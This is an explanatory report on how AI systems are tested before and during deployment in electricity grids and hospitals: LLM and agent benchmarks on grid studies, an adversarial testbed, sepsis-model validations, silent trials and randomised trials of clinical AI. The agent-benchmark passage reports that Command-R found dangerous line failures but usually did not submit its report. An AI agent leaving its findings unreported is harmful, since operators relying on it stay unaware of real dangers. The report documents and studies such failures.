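Limiting the AI's choices is one possible safeguard. When the researchers restricted AI users to small changes as well, performance settled at about −970,000, which was much better than the worst level but far below the average with only a few AI users. An intermediate limit might work better.

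### Language models on power-sector questions

Some control-room tools, such as California's outage assistant, use language models, so utilities also need to know how accurately these models answer questions about power systems. In December 2025, EPRI published a test with more than 2,100 questions written by 94 experts and covering 35 topics. The models tested included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the American Public Power Association, EPRI ran each model three times to measure how much its answers varied.

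| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, leading models | 83–86% correct |
| The same questions without answer options | 27 percentage points lower on average |
| Expert-level open questions, top models | 46–71% correct |
| Effect of allowing web searches | 2–4% higher |

Behr (2025) reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that GPT-5 did best on the difficult open questions. Newer models would probably do better, but utilities should still be wary of multiple-choice scores.

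Lucky guesses probably explain only a small part of the gap. If each question had four options and a model could answer 77% of them without guessing, random guesses on the rest would raise its score to about 83%, a gain of only six points. The options can also help by cueing the right answer or making wrong ones easier to rule out. An engineer who asks a model why a transformer is overheating has no list of possible answers to give it.

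EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice tests overstate AI's real-world performance. EPRI plans to test AI assistants in the daily work of its member utilities, which would also show whether staff notice wrong answers.

### Agents that carry out engineering studies

When a language model agent runs calculations, a tester can check its work by recalculating the physics rather than judging how convincing it sounds. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a simulated network with 46 lines, which has 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs. Each agent could simulate only 80 pairs and had to list the 20 worst. The researchers could check every pair on this small network, but a grid with 10,000 lines would have about 50 million pairs.

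| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random search | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The best method was a simple rule that needs no AI. The rule was one of the agents' tools, so GPT-5.5 could have used it. GPT-5.5's results also varied widely across eight versions of the network. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report, so an engineer waiting for it would usually not learn of those dangers.

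None of the language model agents tried to make the network safer, although they had a tool for changing power plant output. A conventional program that used this tool reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8%. Fixing a problem is a separate skill from finding one, and agents can be unreliable at it too. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), an agent with access to a trusted calculation program repaired 17 of 39 simulated failure cases.

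Mylonas and colleagues also defined a "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous pairs that an agent failed to simulate or failed to report. They counted 52 pairs as dangerous but allowed only 20 in a report, so even a perfect agent would have a rate of 62% (32 ÷ 52). With these settings, the rate can be used to compare agents, but not to measure how often an agent wrongly calls a grid safe.

Agents do much better on small, well-defined problems. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, tested them on 41 types of task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit or choosing settings for protection equipment. The two strongest agents scored 0.995 and 1.000 out of 1 on new versions of the tasks. Cheaper or smaller models, which a utility might prefer in order to save money or keep its data in-house, scored between 0.44 and 0.93, and one of them reported a short-circuit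 current a thousand times too small.

The software around a model also affected its score. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 with one program for running agents and 0.44 with another. A utility has to test the complete product, because a good score for the underlying model may not carry over.

The test itself can also be wrong. In one task, three agents identified the same faulty section of a network, but the marking program rejected their answer. Trashchenkov found that the agents were right. The program that supplied the reference answers had the same error as the marking program, so comparing the two had not revealed it.

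A similar problem could arise if AI replaced the simulator. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for AI that speeds up grid calculations, because operators have to study many more situations as wind and solar power grow. If such a program learned from the same data as the controller it was testing, both could make the same error. Occasional checks with a conventional simulator would reduce this risk.

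### The Mjölnir testbed

Most of these tests measure mistakes that happen without anyone interfering. In April 2026, the US government launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test AI models against deliberate attacks. Users upload a model and choose which attacks to run against it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to reveal private data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has gained access.

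The testbed is for utilities, grid operators, suppliers, research institutions and other qualified organisations. It gives comparable results for different models, so a utility choosing between two demand forecasters could see which is harder to mislead with false data. The utility would need other tests to find out which forecaster is more accurate in normal conditions, and whether control-room staff would notice if either went wrong.

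### Differences from a real grid

Simulated networks are simpler than real ones. Mylonas and colleagues modelled overheating lines but not voltage, so their test could not detect an action that keeps every line within its limit while voltage collapses. Trashchenkov's networks had only a few connection points. A controller that does well on one network may fail on another with a different layout, and the 2026 contest used only one network.

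Many simulations also give the agent perfect information. In the 2020 contest, agents could see the complete state of the network at every step. The operators in Ohio in 2003 lacked this view because their alarm system had failed. *FLARE* (2026) tested language models on restoring power to a local network using degraded data, and counted their unsafe proposals. Changes to the network's layout, local generation or demand had no consistent effect on the results, but the measurements were too uncertain to show that the models could cope with such changes.

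Tests on simulated grids also usually leave out human operators. In the contests, the simulator carries out every permitted action immediately, whereas an operator in a control room may reject good advice, accept bad advice or take too long to decide. Separate experiments are needed to test how people perform with AI.

Finally, the tester decides which rare events to include and how often they happen. The opponent in the 2026 contest planned an attack on each region about every 32 hours, so the share of weeks an agent completes does not reveal how often it would cause a blackout on a real grid. To estimate that, a utility would have to combine the failure rate in each condition with how often the condition occurs:

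expected failures per year = Σ (occurrences per year × share of occurrences in which the AI fails)

Suppose an ordinary line failure happens ten times a year and the AI mishandles one in 10,000. A heatwave with two lines already out happens once in 20 years, and the AI mishandles half of those. On average, the AI would mishandle 0.001 ordinary failures and 0.025 heatwaves a year. A tester who left out the heatwaves would underestimate the total by a factor of 26.

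## Tests on past records and silent trials

Simulators and written test cases contain only what their designers thought to include, so they can miss the blurred scans, faulty sensor readings and unusual combinations of illnesses found in real records. Once a system works in the laboratory, developers can therefore test it on past records, and then on live data while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Neither test exposes patients or electricity customers to the system's mistakes.

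### External validation

Developers usually hold back some of their data, often a random fifth, and test the finished model on it. This reveals whether the model has merely memorised its examples. But the held-back records come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the rest, so the test is weak evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere. For external validation, testers use data from places or times not represented in the data used to build the model.

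Evaluators first freeze the model, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the answers. They then define what counts as a true case, and cut off each patient's record when staff would have needed the prediction. The cut-off is easy to get wrong. If the record includes an antibiotic order, a model can "predict" an infection that a doctor has already found.

A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Hospitals also need the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at the alarm threshold they plan to use.

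### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published an external validation of the model in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan describes the study in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

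Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. These counts give a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, matching the figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUROC was 0.63.

For 1,000 admissions, of which 70 involve sepsis, the results would look like this:

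| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| **Total** | **181** | **819** | **1,000** |

About one alert in eight is correct (23 ÷ 181). The absence of an alert is not very reassuring either, because a patient without one still has a 6% chance of sepsis (47 ÷ 819), compared with 7% for all patients. The model's negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%, only slightly above the 93% of all patients who did not have it.

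Many of the correct alerts also gave staff no new information. In the whole study, only 183 alerts, or about five per 1,000 admissions, concerned patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check 181 patients to find five whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

### Why Epic's own figures looked better

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan gave two reasons for the difference. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and removed scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had acted.

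A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system looked more closely at timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the original model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model looked accurate once the record included those tests and treatments, but by then clinicians already suspected sepsis.

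Singh thought the two teams had defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic's analysis was wrong. But hospitals buy an early warning system so that staff can act sooner than they otherwise would, so the stricter timing better shows the model's value.

Other external validations found AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

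The number of sepsis alerts could also change suddenly within a hospital. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, alerts jumped across 24 US hospitals even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but staff still had to check them all.

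### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

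| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before staff suspected sepsis | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

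The new version beat the old one at every site, but the differences between sites are still large enough to matter. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients.

The last row of the table concerns patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count by then. The researchers left them out because the software cannot give reliable scores that early without a blood count. If they had counted these patients as missed, the sensitivity in Michigan would have been 42% (0.6 × 0.7) instead of 60%. No alert could have given those patients much warning, but a hospital should not expect the software to flag 60% of all patients with sepsis.

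False alarms also remain a burden. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The model was already in use during the test, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both. An alert could therefore lead to the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the old model had already been sending alerts. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

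Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the original. Health systems often install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, a model runs on live data and researchers record its output, but the people making decisions do not see it. The researchers later compare the output with what happened to each patient.

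Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe STEP, software that runs silent trials of AI that reads tissue slides. Three institutions used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from a slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. At set intervals, STEP searches the hospital's systems for eligible patients, sends each new slide to the model, collects the results and logs the whole process, including failures. It gives each combination of slide and model version its own code so that overlapping searches do not process the same slide twice. Researchers can add laboratory test results when they arrive.

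The log of a silent trial reveals problems that past records can hide. For example, a blood result may be stored under the time when a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory did not report it until three hours later. In the old record, the result appears to have been available during those three hours, but in a silent trial the model has to run without it. Campanella and colleagues list other failures that can occur before, during or after a prediction: the search misses an eligible patient, a slide is unavailable, the program crashes, or the answer comes too late to affect treatment.

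Silent running can also reveal that developers chose the wrong patients for their earlier tests. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside medical records, warns about selecting patients using facts that are unknown at the time of the prediction. For example, developers might exclude patients who went home within a day. A live model has to score those patients too, because nobody knows on arrival how long they will stay.

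Researchers can check whether alarms come early enough to help by comparing the time of each silent alarm with when staff first ordered a relevant test or drug. Alarms that consistently come after the order have no value as warnings, even if they are accurate.

The length of a trial depends on how common the condition is. If *s* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the acceptable error either way, then at 95% confidence:

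true cases needed = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 true cases. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital needs about 5,300 admissions to collect that many, and for a rare condition it could take years.

### A silent trial in Toronto

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. In many infants it goes away without treatment, but some need surgery, and doctors may monitor a child for years to find out which. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child will need surgery. They tested it silently at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto from August to December 2020.

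| Test data | Change to the system | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back fifth of the original data | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Added the child's age and the side of the kidney | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Also converted the images to JPEG files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Retrained with data from the first trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

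On live data, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Anyone who looked only at sensitivity would have thought it perfect.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them restored most of its performance. The test on held-back data could not have revealed this problem, because all those images were in the same format.

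The AUROC of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tried several fixes on the same data. The second trial was a fairer test, with 711 new images from 202 children, 75 of which showed kidneys that needed surgery. At a specificity of 54%, only about one in five flagged images would show such a kidney, so the model might help to rule out surgery but could not justify it.

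The results for small groups are less certain. In the second trial, sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six images of girls' kidneys showed an obstruction. Even if the six were independent, a model with a true sensitivity of 61% would get all six right 5% of the time. The outcome is also imperfect because it depends on surgeons' decisions, which vary between doctors and over time.

The team also asked families about the tool during the trial. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

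### How hospitals use silent trials

Campanella and colleagues report that a recent review found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. To their knowledge, only one of these, their own earlier trial of EAGLE, tested a model that reads routinely stained tissue slides.

The Adelaide University researchers who led the review found that methods varied widely and that no formal guidelines existed, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some teams reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital that says it ran a silent trial therefore gives little assurance unless it also says what it measured. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI.

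A silent trial can also supply evidence for the NHS safety process. In one British evaluation, a hospital trust ran AI on chest X-rays without showing radiologists the results. The team used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the DCB0160 safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

### The limits of silence

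Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether a nurse would trust an alert, ignore it after ten false ones, or stop watching a patient who had no alerts. It also cannot show whether patients would be better off. The *DEPLOYR* team regards the effect on patients and hospital operations as the ultimate test, and its system can randomize the model's use to measure that effect.

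Ordinary care can also make a correct alarm count as false. Suppose a silent model correctly recognises early sepsis, and a doctor independently treats the infection before the patient's organs begin to fail. The patient never meets the definition of sepsis, so the alarm is counted as an error. The same thing can happen when staff overlook a case. A definition that requires a blood culture and antibiotics excludes patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, although these are the people an alert could help most. Doctors could reduce both errors by reading a sample of the records.

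Finally, a model's inputs may change once staff can see its output. If alerts lead nurses to measure blood pressure more often, the model receives different data than it did in the silent trial. A hospital therefore needs to keep measuring accuracy after it switches the display on.

### Running a new tool beside the old one

A control room can test a forecasting tool in much the same way. The new tool and the existing one forecast demand at the same hour from the same data, but operators use only the existing tool's forecast. Analysts later compare both forecasts with metered demand. A grid operator such as ERCOT, which averages several models, could score a new model for months before including it in the average.

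As with benchmark scores for medical AI, a good average can hide a few severe errors. A new forecasting tool might have an average error of 2%, against 2.5% for the old one, but underestimate demand on one winter evening by 12%. If the grid has reserves for an error of 5%, the new tool is more dangerous despite its better average. Analysts should also compare the largest errors, especially those that would leave the grid short of power.

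Recommendations are harder to test than forecasts. Demand will be almost the same whichever forecast the operator reads, but the state of the grid depends on what the operator does. Suppose an AI system recommends switching off a line at 5 p.m. and the operator reduces a wind farm's output instead. By 5.05 p.m., the grid is in a different state from the one it would be in if the operator had followed the recommendation. Analysts can judge the first recommendation by simulating it from the recorded state of the grid, but they cannot judge a whole evening of AI control from the log.

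For this reason, parallel running complements simulation but does not replace it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to AI that learns by trial and error, recommends testing a controller on held-out scenarios, in a simulator and on a replay in a digital copy of the system before running it beside the working controller. The new controller should control a small part of the real system only after these steps, and with safeguards. The guide also recommends testing the switch back to the old controller before full use. Keeping the old tool running in the background would help, as the four US health systems did with the original sepsis model after they switched to the new one.

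### Demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Parallel running tests a tool only in the conditions that occur during the trial. A forecasting tool that passed a year-long trial in 2019 would not have been tested on offices, schools and factories closing within days. Standard methods rely on the weather, the calendar and recent demand, none of which indicated that people were about to stay at home.

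Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, compared day-ahead forecasts with actual demand at seven US grid operators. Their measure was the mean absolute percentage error:

error = average of |forecast − actual demand| ÷ actual demand

The table gives the error in 2020 as a percentage, with the figure for the same month of 2019 in brackets.

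| Month | California (CAISO) | Midcontinent (MISO) | New York (NYISO) | Texas (ERCOT) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4 (2.7) | 2.9 (1.6) | 2.3 (2.8) | 1.8 (2.7) | 3.0 (2.6) |
| April | 3.9 (2.8) | 3.0 (1.3) | 2.7 (3.1) | 2.3 (2.2) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| May | 6.0 (2.7) | 1.7 (1.3) | 2.0 (3.2) | 2.9 (2.3) | 3.1 (2.4) |
| June | 4.3 (4.1) | 2.4 (1.8) | 2.4 (3.1) | 2.5 (3.0) | 2.8 (2.8) |

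The error more than doubled at MISO in April and in California in May, but the average across the seven rose only slightly. Ruan and colleagues considered the overall effect limited. They also cite California's grid operator, which reported that the stay-at-home order did not affect reliability. A sudden fall in demand is usually less dangerous than a sudden rise, because it leaves power plants idle instead of leaving customers short of power.

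The effect was larger in northern Italy, where the grid operator Terna's average error was about four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). Manual corrections, such as treating every day as a weekend, helped only partly. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that errors in Germany and California were still much larger in April 2020 than a year earlier.

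The choice of measure and period can change the conclusion. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that California's mean error was smaller in 2020 than in 2019, which seems to contradict the table. That study averaged positive and negative errors together, so a forecast 1,000 MW too high in the morning and 1,000 MW too low in the evening would have an average error of zero. It also found larger errors in New York in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order, while the monthly figures above show an improvement. A grid operator comparing two tools should choose the measure and period before looking at the results.

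### Record heat and AI weather forecasts

Electricity demand depends heavily on temperature, so an error in the weather forecast can make the demand forecast wrong. AI weather models are now often more accurate on average than conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. But Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models underestimated how often record temperatures would occur and how extreme they would be.

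Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The earlier tests mostly used AI models that forecast a single temperature and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C, such a model would forecast 39°C and give no sign that the record might be broken. A probabilistic model produces many possible forecasts, and about half of them would exceed the record.

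Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two probabilistic AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also come in sets. They used land temperatures from 2022. In the table, a ratio above 1 means record temperatures occurred more often than the forecasts implied.

| Forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead |
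|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

A utility using the uncorrected ECMWF forecasts would have had no warning of about four in ten records. The statistical correction eliminated most of these misses but predicted too many records. The AI models missed about as few records as the corrected forecasts, and their probabilities were much closer to what happened.

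For a utility, this is a good reason to ask for a range of forecasts instead of a single temperature. It is weaker evidence about dangerous heatwaves, because the study counted any temperature as a record if it was higher than all those from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. An unusually mild January night could therefore count, although it would put little strain on the grid. The study also covered only one year and did not test wind, which determines the output of wind farms.

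Even with a perfect weather forecast, the demand forecast could still be wrong, because the demand model's training data may not include such heat. Models built from decision trees, for example, can barely predict demand above the highest level in their training data. A utility can check for this by training the model on past records without the hottest weeks, then using it to forecast those weeks.

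## Patient trials and staged release

After a silent trial, researchers still need to test what happens when staff use the AI. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose which patients or staff get the AI, then compare the results of the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI and how staff respond to it. Staff may follow good advice, ignore it or spend longer on each patient, and the trial measures the combined effect.

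Trials are slow and expensive, and some systems cannot be tested in one. The main alternative is staged release, in which a company or regulator expands a system's use or reduces its supervision in steps, with each step depending on the results so far.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. For the other half, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

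The main hazard was missed cancers, because most mammograms no longer had a second reader. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

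| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one extra case for every 2,800 women. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI therefore passed, but the trial did not establish the 12% reduction reported in headlines.

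The saving in work is clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which is about what we would expect from the design. If one mammogram in ten scored 10, radiologists would make 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a fall of 45%.

Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. About 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, then appeared between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms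 within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the women who had them would have been treated unnecessarily.

This also affects the sensitivity figures, because the trial calculated sensitivity as:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been higher, at 78% (338 ÷ 431). The results do not include deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure. They also apply only to this way of using the software, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would require separate evidence.

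### A second check for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda's AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concern, and a yellow one means the officer can read optional advice. A red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

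*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic; 57 had it and 49 did not. Randomising patients instead would have caused a problem, because clinicians could have used what they learned from the AI with one patient when treating the next. The tool also ran silently for the 49, so the researchers could see the warnings those clinicians would have received.

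A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
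| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

By these figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Even with the AI, the doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits, so either care was often poor or the standard was strict.

The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually hides a real difference instead of creating a false one. A more serious concern is that clinicians with the AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. Doctors who see only the notes may mistake a fuller record for better care.

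At first, many clinicians did not act on the warnings. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once, and fixed the problem. Managers also coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% in the AI group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to rule out chance, and 13% afterwards. Laboratory tests of GPT-4o could not have predicted this change, because it depended on the clinic's computers and managers.

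The extra checking took time. A typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it.

The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the AI did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

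### The trial that found no clear benefit

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away.

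Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial therefore did not show that the AI reduced treatment failure.

The raw and adjusted comparisons give opposite results because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and 24 saw one without it, while at another, 90 did and 585 did not. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures in the raw totals.

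Treatment failure was so rare that the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A common approximation gives the number of patients each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average failure rate and *d* is the difference between the groups. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 75,000 patients per group. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people in total to detect a meaningful difference.

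Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the AI. They also reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases, so clinicians may have lost some of the advice's benefit by using it poorly.

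The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the AI was safe in this trial but could not rule out rare harms. They noted that Penda's care was already closely supervised, so the AI might help more in clinics with lower standards. However, long-term reliance on it could erode clinicians' skills.

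### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a state office that can suspend certain rules so companies can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI renews prescriptions for up to 192 drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI then recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

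Another company, Nolla Health, went further in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), its AI examines photographs of a patient's face and writes a first prescription for acne, choosing from eight creams and gels. The table also includes a third company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions and must hand over to a person if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

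| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Accounts of Nolla's last stage differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample instead of a monthly one. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

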